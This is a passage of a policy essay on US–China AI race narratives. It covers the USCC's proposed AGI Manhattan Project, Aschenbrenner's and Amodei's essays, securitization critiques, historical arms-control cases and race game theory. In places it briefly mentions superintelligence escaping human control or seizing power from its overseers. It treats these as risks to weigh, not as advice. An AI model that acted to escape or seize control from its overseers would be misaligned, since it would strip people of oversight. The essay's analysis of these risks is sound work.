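Steve Hsu, an American physicist, gave a more recent account after meeting investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024. Gwern summarized it in the comment that Lovely reprinted. According to Hsu, Chinese science rewards safe work that other scientists will cite, and nobody wanted to spend $1 billion on a single training run without clear support from China's top leaders. The government was focused on chips, Taiwan and the aging population. People felt what Hsu called a "quiet confidence" that if the Americans found something important, China could copy it within a few years and sell it more cheaply, as the carmaker BYD did to Tesla.

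This account is secondhand, and people who knew of a secret program were unlikely to tell a visiting podcaster. Still, Hsu has predicted for years that China would overtake the West in science, so he had no obvious reason to play down its efforts. He also thought China was very good at large projects once the government set a clear target. If he is right, there was no race in 2024, but one could start soon after Chinese leaders decided to compete.

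### How the story spread

The claim predates the commission's report. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials looked into it and concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The *New Yorker* reported this, and Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts it. The article is drawn from a forthcoming paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and three co-authors.

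Their history of the story goes roughly like this:

- **2017–2019.** China's plan alarms defense circles in Washington. Mark Zuckerberg tells the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies.
- **2021.** A national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, asks for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.
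- **2022–2024.** The Biden administration restricts chip sales. After ChatGPT, some officials come to believe that AGI is close, will arrive suddenly, and will give lasting dominance to whoever has it first.
- **2025.** The Trump administration keeps the race but changes the finish line. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, calls the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy, winning means that the world runs on American technology.

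Companies cited China when they asked for military contracts or fewer safety rules, and on both sides of the argument over chip exports. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, at least once for every policy it wanted. A fellow at the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

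That a claim is profitable doesn't make it false. Palantir would gain from a race whether or not China was running in one, and Transformer allows that some of the people who spread the story sincerely believe it. The history does explain how a claim with so little behind it could reach the top of a list of recommendations to Congress without anyone asking for the evidence. (Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of the groups that the article says shaped thinking under Biden. The author discloses this, and the criticism of the funder counts in the article's favor.)

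The article is stronger on China itself. The government's main AI program, called AI+, aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may only mean software with many uses. Chinese funding doesn't look like that of a crash program either. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that says it wants AGI, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, because they think AGI needs a body to learn from the physical world.

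Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI across manufacturing, medicine and government. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes a similar case. Transformer also quotes Chan, so these sources are less independent than they appear. *Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper by the commission's own researchers, repeated the 2024 definition of AGI and contrasted it with China's "General AI", which is meant to raise productivity. A commission press release later said that the two countries have "fundamentally different theories of how AI leadership is won". That is hard to reconcile with Helberg's claim that China was racing toward the same goal.

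Transformer slightly overstates its case when it says that China has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state program would need. In 2024, the USCC described a national network that would pool the capacity of data centers across China, with about $6 billion from the government and at least $28 billion from other investors. As far as anyone has shown, the network is for sharing computing power among many users, which is very different from a single huge training run, but it would still give the government a starting point.

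Several Chinese companies were trying to build AGI in 2024, but there was no public evidence that the government was directing them to, though a secret program can't be ruled out. The commission was asking Congress to spend a great deal of money because of what China was doing, so it should have presented more evidence than a plan from 2017.

### China's ambitions since 2024

By late 2026, there was more evidence that China's AI ambitions went beyond useful software. In its five-year plan, released that March, China said it would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this cautious, and "explore" is a weak commitment. But the earlier AI+ policy had left out general AI, and the leadership uses five-year plans to communicate its priorities to ministries and local governments.

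The best evidence is from November, when China proposed rules to restrict exports of its most advanced AI models and set up a state-owned National Data Group, according to a bulletin listed on USCC's *Research* page. Chinese companies had built much of their reputation by letting anyone download their models. The government now wants the power to stop this, probably because it has begun to see the best models as strategic assets. Alternatively, it may want the limits as leverage in trade talks with the United States, which is how it used its restrictions on rare earth exports in 2025.

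The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report the same month that giving models away is a deliberate strategy. It argues that China wants the rest of the world to depend on its technology, supports the effort with state policy and capital, and has now begun to charge for it. This may fit with the proposed export rules if China gives away good models and keeps the best. But the strategy is meant to win markets, and China isn't well placed to reach AGI first if, as the committee also finds, much of its apparent progress comes from copying American models.

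Together, these steps make it harder to say, as Hsu did in 2024, that nobody at the top is interested. A government might take them before a crash program or without ever wanting one.

### What the commission did next

The AGI program did not appear among the public recommendations again. The following table compares the three annual reports.

| Report | Recommendations | Main proposals on AI and related technology |
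|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 32, ten of them key | A program to reach AGI first |
| November 2025 | 28, ten of them key | Renting advanced chips to China through the cloud instead of selling them; tracking chips; a national goal for quantum computing by 2030; one classified recommendation |
| November 2026 | 30, ten of them key | Security reviews of Chinese open-weight models for sensitive uses; new conditions on chip exports; a national data initiative |

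The second key recommendation of the 2025 report is in a classified annex. The public text says only that it concerns "advanced technology competition" with China, so it may or may not be about AGI.

The quantum goal that year looks like a better-prepared version of the AGI proposal. Unlike that proposal, it has a deadline, three uses that would count as success (codebreaking, drug discovery and materials science), and a list of laboratories and training programs for Congress to fund. The 2025 plan for chips also takes a different approach to competition. Under the "rent" model, Chinese customers could use powerful American chips only over the internet, through providers that would have to verify their identities and report suspicious activity. That would hold China back, or at least let Washington monitor how it uses the chips, without requiring the government to build anything.

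New members explain little of the change. Four of the 12 members left between the two reports, including Helberg, who joined the State Department. The eight who stayed included Schriver and Kuiken, who were chair and vice chair by November 2026, according to USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026).

By August 2026, Kuiken had another priority. He told Reuters that a national data strategy was "our most important recommendation", according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网. The commission had just reported that American companies have nearly used up the training data on the open internet, while China is collecting factory, vehicle and robot data that nobody can download. Kuiken had led a delegation to China in July, the commission's first in seven years, and complained that his hosts had refused many of the meetings he requested.

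The March 2026 research paper helps explain the new interest in data. According to the USCC, China's factories produce more data as they use more AI, and open models let them use it with fewer advanced chips. China could therefore build a lasting advantage in industry even if American controls kept it from training the best models. A program to reach AGI first would do little to prevent this unless AGI arrived soon enough to make factory data unimportant.

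The 2026 report took the same approach. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, describes the data initiative, independent security reviews for Chinese models in critical infrastructure, and a rule that exporters must certify that chip sales to China don't use up manufacturing capacity America needs. None of these measures is a program to build AGI. On December 3, 2026, according to the USCC, Kuiken and another commissioner argued for tighter chip controls. The commission never announced that it had dropped the 2024 proposal, and it may simply have moved on, since it writes a new list every year. But the member who thought of the AGI program was no longer calling it the most important thing Congress could do.

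### Manhattan or Apollo

Lovely quoted someone who found it telling that the commission didn't call its program an Apollo Project. Kuiken used both names when he explained the idea to Axios, because both programs had relied on contracts with industry. Both did, but the contracts were different from the ones AI companies would want. DuPont charged a fee of one dollar to build and run the reactors that made plutonium, and the government owned the reactors and their output. The commission doesn't say who would own an AGI built under its program.

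The tools the commission recommends fit the Apollo program better than the Manhattan Project. Congress debated Apollo's budget in public every year, a civilian agency ran it, President Kennedy gave it the DX rating in April 1962, and everyone could see whether it had succeeded. The name "Manhattan Project" implies secrecy, military control and a weapon, but the recommendation's only step in that direction is to have the secretary of defense assign the DX rating.

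The commission's proposal would signal to China that America is building a decisive weapon, but it includes no new measures to keep China from stealing it. If AGI really would decide wars, there is a case for naming the program after the Manhattan Project rather than Apollo, because a program as open as Apollo would hand its results to China. But then the commission should have proposed secrecy as well.

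A program's name can also affect how other countries respond to it. The Soviet Union had little to fear from an American Moon landing, and in September 1963 Kennedy even proposed at the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together. An American president seems unlikely to make a similar offer about a program named after the one that built the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

The comparison spread anyway, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons argues that nuclear weapons have become the dominant analogy for AI, ahead of electricity and the Industrial Revolution, and that this is misdirecting policy. Gibbons, who studies nuclear weapons policy, still finds the comparison useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI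 company can decide almost alone to release a model that might harm millions of people. Both cases raise the question of whether one person should have so much power. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans tell pollsters they are uncomfortable leaving the decision to one person.

The analogy fails because nuclear weapons and AI models cause harm differently once someone decides to use or release them. A nuclear weapon does its damage within the hour, and its owner chooses the target. A company that releases an AI model makes it available to huge numbers of people, and the harm comes later, when some of them use it to attack a power grid or design a pathogen. Gibbons cites two experts who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the nuclear world has no equivalent to publicly releasing a powerful technology that its users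 can keep improving. A government that thinks of AI as a bomb will therefore concentrate on having it first and may neglect who else can use it. The commission's 2024 recommendation does not address this. Its 2026 proposals on open-weight models begin to, but only for Chinese models.

Chinese officials mostly use a different comparison. China's main economic planning agency has likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to Transformer. Tabarrok made the same comparison when he argued that no one runs a Manhattan Project for electricity. This comparison is also imperfect, because electricity never posed a risk of escaping human control. But it suits a technology that countries can adopt at different speeds and all profit from, and it gives a government less reason to see coming second as defeat.

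Gibbons wants to "create space and time" for the American government to deal with the threats from advanced AI. If the commission's program worked as hoped, those threats would arrive sooner, and the commission didn't ask Congress for anything to help the government prepare for them.

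## Whether these texts protect the nation or humanity

The commission asked Congress to acquire AGI and didn't mention protecting anyone from it. Aschenbrenner and Amodei also want to stay ahead of China, but both worry that people could lose control of AI. Securitization theory, the study of how speakers turn an issue into a matter of survival, suggests four questions for comparing the three texts.

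| Question | *Situational Awareness* | *Machines of Loving Grace* | The commission's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the threat? | "Xi getting AGI first", and an AI "we cannot yet fully control" | Dictatorships that use AI for propaganda and surveillance | None named, though "racing to" AGI implies a rival |
| Who needs protection? | "the free world—and all of humanity" | Democracies, then everyone, in an "eternal 1991" | The United States, through "U.S. AGI leadership" |
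| Whom does the speaker have to persuade? | AI researchers, then "the men and women in DC" | AI companies and democratic governments | Congress |
| What is the extraordinary measure? | A government project, with "trillions for chips and power" | A coalition with "robust military superiority" | "a Manhattan Project-like program" |

The USCC's answers are the simplest. Elsewhere in its report, it writes that China wants to displace the United States as the leading power, so the rival is clear enough. But its recommendation doesn't address whether people could control AGI, a question that Amodei and Aschenbrenner both raise. Amodei opens his essay by saying that he thinks and talks a lot about AI's risks, and in 2026 he included loss of control in his list of dangers that every large model should be tested for. If AGI turned out to be uncontrollable, he and Aschenbrenner would have to change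 their plans, while the USCC could leave its recommendation unchanged.

Amodei wants to protect something larger than a state, which in the 2024 essay is mostly a form of government he thinks is good for everyone. Securitization theorists call this kind of belief "inclusive universalism".

It is harder to tell whether Aschenbrenner wants to protect the nation or humanity. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, the end of his series, he reduces "AGI realism" to three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". The third covers two risks to everyone, that people might annihilate one another with new weapons or fail to control "the alien species we're summoning". He calls these risks "manageable".

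### Futerman's critique

Gideon Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner*, published on the EA Forum in July 2024, is the most thorough attack on this position. Futerman starts from the idea that people decide what counts as a security threat. A country might bomb a launch site across the border after a missile killed five people, but nobody would expect it to bomb a coal plant there whose smoke killed ten people a year. So a writer who calls AGI a security threat is choosing to treat it as one, and must also choose whose security is at stake.

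Futerman thinks Aschenbrenner mainly wants to protect the United States rather than humanity. Two of Aschenbrenner's three tenets are about American power, and he writes that the country "must win". He sees China as the threat, and worries most that it or another adversary will steal an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. Futerman suggests that a writer mainly concerned with humanity would most fear the explosion itself. He grants that Aschenbrenner often speaks for the whole free world, but thinks this leads in practice to the same policies as putting the United States first, as it did in the Cold War.

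Futerman expects that once officials see AI as a question of national survival, they will drop the options that would protect everyone, such as a moratorium or a single international project. They would make decisions in secret. The people most worried about safety would lose influence, as the atomic scientists did when the national security establishment took over their subject. A nuclear-armed rival might attack before an American superintelligence could disarm it. Futerman supports better security for model weights, but he thinks governments can require that through ordinary politics.

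Futerman also finds Aschenbrenner's case against a pause circular. Aschenbrenner dismisses calls to pause AI as "clearly not the way" before he introduces AGI realism, and then cites AGI realism as the reason America can't pause.

Futerman gives three reasons why an appeal on behalf of humanity could work better for AI than it has for the climate. A moratorium on AGI would affect far fewer people than giving up fossil fuels. AI companies have also said publicly that their products might endanger everyone, which makes it awkward for them to deny it later. And if AGI costs as much as Aschenbrenner says, perhaps nobody will build it unless a government declares an emergency, so not declaring one would delay it. This last argument looks weak now, because private companies have kept paying for larger systems without such a declaration.

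### Checking the word counts

Futerman supports his reading by counting terms in *Situational Awareness*. He finds "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. He says three of the seven uses of "existential" refer to an "existential race" with China and only one refers unambiguously to a risk that AGI poses to humanity.

The first two totals look about right. The introduction and the last three parts of the series, which cover China, the project and AGI realism, contain about 20 of the 31 uses of "national security" and four of the six uses of "humanity". But the contrast is weaker when the words are read in context.

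About half the uses of "national security" come from the part of *Situational Awareness* that forecasts a government project. Five of those are in the phrase "the national security state", a name for a group of agencies. Aschenbrenner uses the phrase to predict who will get involved, not to say whom they should protect. Futerman's count of "humanity" also leaves out "mankind", which Aschenbrenner uses five times in the same parts of the series.

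Futerman says Aschenbrenner comes closest to treating humanity as what needs protection in a line about the duty to serve the free world and all of humanity. At least two other lines come closer. Aschenbrenner writes that humanity "barely evaded self-destruction during the Cold War", and near the end he asks whether it will "skirt self-destruction once more".

The uses of "existential" vary. One is about Covid. Another calls AGI an existential challenge for US national security, which supports Futerman better than any word count could. In a third, Aschenbrenner writes of "the greatest existential risk posed by AGI". He explains that he means new weapons of mass death, so the danger comes from people, although the phrase alone sounds like a danger to humanity from AI.

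Counts like these can show what a writer keeps coming back to, but not whether the nation is the writer's goal or a means to some other goal. Without a similar text for comparison, it is also hard to say whether 31 uses in 165 pages is a lot. The commission's recommendation contains neither "national security" nor "humanity", so this measure would class it as neutral, although it is the most purely national of the three texts.

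It is more useful to ask what a writer would give up for each goal. Aschenbrenner would use part of a long lead to work on safety, but if the lead were short he expects America to race ahead, though he clearly dreads it. He doesn't say whether he would let China catch up if the alternative were to build something nobody could control. He comes closest in an imagined meeting about a three-month delay and stolen model weights, where he leaves the decision to whoever is in command. He wants to protect humanity, but he never says that this should come first when it conflicts with protecting the nation.

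### Sears on why great powers fail to act

Futerman's evidence that a national framing is dangerous comes mainly from the dissertation of Nathan Sears, who asked why states so often fail to protect humanity from dangers of their own making. No world government can declare an emergency for everyone, so in Sears's theory the great powers have to agree that an emergency exists. Their leaders weigh two competing accounts of the danger, one in which it threatens all people and states should practice mutual restraint, and another in which it threatens the nation and the state should seek more power.

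The abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* lists three things that decide which account prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence domestic groups have over the government, and what leaders believe about the threat. When these favor the national account, leaders fear one another more than the shared danger, and the effort to protect humanity fails.

Futerman reports that Sears looked at ten cases. Four went at least partly well: nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole, and nuclear winter (the theory that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun). The other six are the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the more recent "climate emergency", biodiversity loss, and AI. Sears studied three cases in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972,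 and AI from 2014 on.

### The Baruch Plan and the ozone layer

The atomic energy case ended with the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, told the United Nations that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from the uranium mines onward, and inspect all other nuclear activity. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of countries that cheated. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

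This met nearly all the conditions of securitization theory. A speaker with authority named a threat to the whole world and proposed a measure that would have limited every country's sovereignty. But the most important audience, the Soviet government, rejected the proposal.

The two governments disagreed mainly about the order of the steps. The American plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb program while the United States still had a monopoly, so if the arrangement collapsed halfway, only America would have the bomb. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to ban and destroy the weapons first and work out the controls afterward. A collapse halfway through his plan would have left America without its bombs and with no reliable way of knowing whether the Soviets were building some.

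The talks dragged on while the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post about a 2026 journal article, President Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

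The ozone layer fared better. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in it over Antarctica every spring. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the chemicals responsible, which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

In Sears's terms, the danger to everyone outweighed national rivalry in the Montreal Protocol, but there was much less rivalry to overcome. A country that secretly kept making CFCs would have gained slightly cheaper refrigerators but no power over its neighbors. Large manufacturers such as DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, and the treaty limited trade with countries that didn't join.

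AGI is much more like the bomb if Aschenbrenner is right about its military value. Tegmark argues that nobody could control it, in which case a country that cheated would gain nothing and AGI would be more like the ozone problem, at least once governments believed him. Futerman points out that, unlike the bomb in 1946, superintelligence does not exist yet, so neither side would have to trust the other with a monopoly while the agreement took effect. He adds that the Baruch Plan took only about a year to draft and negotiate, which matters if time is short. But that plan failed, so it is weak evidence about how long a successful one would take.

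### How much ten cases can prove

The contrast between atomic energy and ozone fits Sears's theory, but it also fits a simpler one, that states give up technologies when they have little to lose by doing so. On that view, leaders talked about the nation because the bomb was useful to the nation, and different language would have changed nothing. The Baruch Plan supports the simpler theory fairly well. Few diplomats have appealed to the survival of humanity more plainly than Baruch did, yet the order of the steps in his proposal was enough to defeat it.

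A researcher trying to separate the two explanations would want cases with similar military stakes in which leaders described the danger differently. Ten cases are unlikely to contain many such pairs. These ten also cover only about six separate subjects, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. One of those subjects is AI, where the outcome isn't known.

Even the list of successes is open to dispute. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, asks in *Nathan Sears* (2023) whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as one, because the Soviets cheated and built the largest biological weapons program ever. He also suggests that the limits on missile defense, which are not on Sears's list, were an excellent example of great powers cooperating. Both changes together would turn four successes in 10 cases into four in 11, which is about the same rate,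 but a different set of successes may point to a different explanation. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) count no successful attempts for nuclear weapons or climate change. They look for the reason in how people think about time, since accepting such a threat means accepting that humanity's time could run out.

The theory can also become true by definition. Sears counts a case as a failure when states don't do enough to remove the danger, and he explains failures by saying that the great powers put their own security first. If the only evidence for their priorities is that they didn't do enough, the explanation adds nothing. Detailed case studies can avoid this by showing what leaders believed before they acted, but Sears did only three.

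The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that national security and the security of humanity do not always compete. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer nuclear rivals, and the treaty let them keep their own weapons, so each made the world somewhat safer by pursuing its own interests. Lewis-Jones (2025) writes in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that the two kinds of security are "often intertwined". Futerman's theory of how to stop an AI race also relies on self-interest. He thinks rival governments might agree to a ban because neither can be sure of winning.

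Rivalry aside, governments can also fail to act because most of the risk falls after their current leaders leave office. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, a 2026 forum post, builds on Sears but puts more weight on time. Many people think nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far worse. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, the risk is about 4% over a president's four-year term and 63% over a century. Each president has a reason to leave the problem to the next one, and by the time everyone agrees on the danger, the country has built its defenses around the weapons. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that nuclear war might well kill them, but most don't name it among their country's biggest problems. The post suggests that AI could follow the same pattern if each new model brings large profits and only a little more risk.

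Sears's work makes it plausible that fear of a rival crowds out fear of a shared danger, which is a good reason not to stir up fear of a rival carelessly. But to blame an essay, Futerman also needs evidence that how people describe a danger changes what states do about it, and these cases provide very little.

### Does the forecast bring about what it predicts?

Aschenbrenner calls his forecast descriptive. Futerman calls it "performative", meaning that it helps bring about what it predicts. Both could be right, since a forecast can help to make itself accurate. Aschenbrenner's is performative only if it has made a national project more likely. For that to happen, the right people have to read it and act differently because of it, in ways that resemble what he predicted.

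Many people read "Situational Awareness". Within weeks, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) gave a general audience ten takeaways and called the series "useful" and "eye-opening". In the comments on Futerman's post, one reader admitted that reading Aschenbrenner had left them much more convinced that national security was the best path, and that they now felt "a little chastened". Another commenter agreed with much of the forecast but thought the style was designed to make the forecast come true. They disliked the talk of a small circle of people who understand, the hints that early believers could get rich, and what looked like coordinated praise on the day of publication. Joseph Miller replied that most of these were factual claims, and that there is nothing wrong with making them if they are true.

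*Questionable Narratives of "Situational Awareness"*, another forum critique, argues that Aschenbrenner's "nationalistic narratives" make it easier for people to dismiss everything else he says.

There is much less evidence that officials acted because of Aschenbrenner, and Michael Kuiken didn't mention him when explaining where the commission's idea came from. The results don't look much like the forecast either. Dubach notes that President Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025, which put federal laboratories to work on AI for science, used the language of the Manhattan Project without creating the institution Aschenbrenner predicted.

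The essays probably helped make a national AGI project an ordinary topic of discussion, but no such project exists so far.

Futerman's worry about the future is still reasonable, because experts have influenced governments with mistaken warnings before. Aschenbrenner suggests in his introduction that he and his peers may be remembered "like Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller". Leo Szilard's warning about a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, although Germany turned out to be far behind. In the 1980s, Edward Teller helped persuade American officials of false claims about Soviet capabilities during the debate over "Star Wars" missile defense. Calling a project "inevitable" may also weaken opposition, since opponents who believe it have a reason to stop resisting and try to join the project.

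### The case for speaking of national security

Stephen Clare, who defended Aschenbrenner in the forum discussion, thought Futerman paid too much attention to narratives and too little to incentives. Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could last, whatever language its supporters use, because governments that feared AI would also see that a few months' delay might leave them behind forever, and each would be tempted to restart its program in secret. He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few hundred more would have gained little. If no country had warheads, the first to build some could threaten all the others, and he thinks a ban on superintelligence would be unstable in the same way.

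Futerman conceded that he had missed this passage. That weakens his complaint about circular reasoning, since Aschenbrenner has an independent argument against relying on a treaty. Futerman replied that the argument depends on how states behave, and that states that mostly want safety, not dominance, may prefer a ban to a race they could lose. Clare also thought Aschenbrenner far too dismissive of international cooperation. But he asked Futerman to show that treating AI as a national security issue is more dangerous than pursuing an agreement that might collapse and that has its own risks, such as the spread of the technology or a lasting dictatorship. Futerman had already acknowledged that his post was not a full defense of the alternative.

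Clare also argued that Aschenbrenner wants an American lead only as a means of protecting everyone's future. Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in freedom because he doesn't know what the right values are, and he wants a world in which people can go on disagreeing and correcting their mistakes. Futerman answered that a race for humanity's sake has the same effects as a race for America's sake, and he doubted that the American security establishment would protect a variety of values. He is right about the race itself, but motives would matter more afterward, because a winner that cares about other countries is more likely to share the benefits and leave its rivals alone, as Aschenbrenner proposes.

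Futerman also gives Aschenbrenner too little credit for his worries about AI itself. In Aschenbrenner's account, the project's leaders have to prevent "rogue superintelligence that tries to seize control from its human overseers". One of the last questions he asks in the series is whether we will tame superintelligence or it will tame us, though he is more optimistic about the answer than Futerman.

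The practical defense of appealing to national security is that governments listen to such warnings. Appeals on behalf of humanity have mostly failed, by Sears's own account, and someone who expects AGI within three years may not want to wait for politics to improve. But the two kinds of appeal can lead to different policies. In the forum discussion, a reader cited Holden Karnofsky's 2021 distinction between a "caution" frame, in which the danger is moving too fast, and a "competition" frame, in which the danger is that the wrong country or company gets there first. Actions that look important in one frame often look harmful in the other, and Karnofsky worried that people would overrate competition by default.

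The commission's recommendation suggests that he was right to worry. Its members seem to have arrived at the competition frame without Aschenbrenner's help, so he can't be blamed for it. But this also means that officials didn't need to read another essay to believe that America must lead. They were much less likely to think of the dangers in his third tenet on their own, and the commission left those out.

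## Whether a national project would provoke war or a rival project

Futerman's critique of Aschenbrenner asked governments to put humanity ahead of the nation. Five months later, he and a co-author made a case that could also persuade an official who cares only about the nation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions that they think any supporter of a race has to make:

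1. The first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, meaning superiority so large that even a nuclear-armed rival cannot resist.
2. States are rational, understand what superintelligence would do, and care most about their own survival.

They don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who holds both should expect a race to endanger the United States itself. A rival might attack before the project succeeded. If the project succeeded, people might lose control of the result. If they kept control, the few people in command would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier.

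The point about control is clever because it doesn't depend on how hard AI is to align. An AI that can defeat every other army can presumably defeat its owner's, so the first assumption makes a loss of control as bad as it could be. It also makes a loss of control more likely, because a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in ability, which leaves researchers very little time to check that their methods of control still work. If AI improved gradually, other countries would catch up or step in before anyone's advantage became decisive. But Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and the risk could be higher than with slow progress and still be small.

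### Could superintelligence disarm a nuclear power?

The first assumption is much stronger than the claim that superintelligence would win wars. China can deter an American attack as long as a few of its missiles would survive and reach American cities, so a decisive advantage would have to remove that threat.

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner says he thinks superintelligence would let a country defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. He suggests that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

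His evidence on missile defense is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped about 99% of some 300 missiles and drones. But more than half of those were slow drones and cruise missiles, and all of them carried ordinary explosives, so the few that got through did little harm. If a country fired 600 nuclear warheads at a defense that stopped 99%, six would still arrive. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States would risk losing even one major city in a war with China. The defense would have to be nearly perfect, and a president would have to trust it without a realistic test.

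*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. The paper also suggests that people who speculate about this may be like gorillas wondering how humans might beat them. That comparison is a fair reason not to rule out that the methods would work, though it gives no reason to believe they would.

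The belief that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear-armed state can lead to war even if it is false, because a government that fears a disarming strike may put its missiles on hair-trigger alert or attack first. The prize for winning the race, however, depends on superintelligence actually having that capability.

### Why a rival might attack

If Chinese leaders learned that an American project was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they could accept permanent inferiority or attack the data centers and chip factories the project depends on. An all-out nuclear war would be at least as bad for them as losing the race, but America would want to avoid one too. Katzke and Futerman think China might therefore risk a limited attack with hacking, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. It would have to act before the project succeeded, because afterward it would have nothing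 left to threaten America with.

American advocates have given China reasons to worry. Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei's hopes for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", which a Chinese official could easily read as a plan to end Chinese independence. They also cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game is only weak support, because its players didn't risk the losses of a real war.

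Aschenbrenner agrees, writing in a note that there will be a "big incentive" to disable enemy computing clusters before anyone pulls irreversibly ahead. He hopes that his offer to China will prevent "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. He also worries about how many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which he compares to most of the world's uranium being in Berlin in 1960.

Better security makes this problem worse. If China can steal the model weights, it keeps up and the American lead disappears. If it can't, it has lost its one peaceful way of keeping up. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war:

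- Its rivals haven't realized that superintelligence matters. But then nobody is racing America, and it has no reason to hurry.
- It hides the project. But electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away.
- China thinks it can win. But then the race is so close that America has no time to spare for safety.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why China might not attack an American AGI project even if it understood the danger. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. An attack might not destroy the program. And it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks as harmless as a building full of computers. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a similar gamble would be most likely if an intelligence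 explosion were plainly under way.

A government can also know that superintelligence matters without knowing when it will arrive. Katzke and Futerman's argument requires the final jump to be sudden, because otherwise it wouldn't be decisive, but the more sudden it is, the less warning a rival gets. China might have to choose between attacking a half-built data center years too early and attacking too late. I expect governments would hesitate in that position, which makes war less likely than *The Manhattan Trap* suggests but a rival project more likely, because China can start one before it is certain.

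### Two versions of the race

People who think a race is inevitable usually picture it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building superintelligence whatever the other does. In the example below, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
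| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| US builds | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, America gets a payoff of 12 by building and 10 by holding back. If China builds, America gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. America therefore builds in either case, and so does China. Each ends up with 1, when both would have got 10 by holding back. Neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back, because each side gains by breaking it.

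Katzke and Futerman think the race is really a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. They use these values:

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US builds | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is the payoff for building alone, which falls from 12 to 2. If China holds back, America now prefers to hold back too. Mutual restraint becomes stable because neither country gains by building alone. Mutual racing is also stable, since a country that holds back alone gets 0.

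Katzke and Futerman disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about whether winning the race is better than having no race. They rate victory low because the winner may have been through a war, lost control of its AI or lost its democracy. Aschenbrenner expects a well-run project to avoid all three, so he would put the payoff closer to 12.

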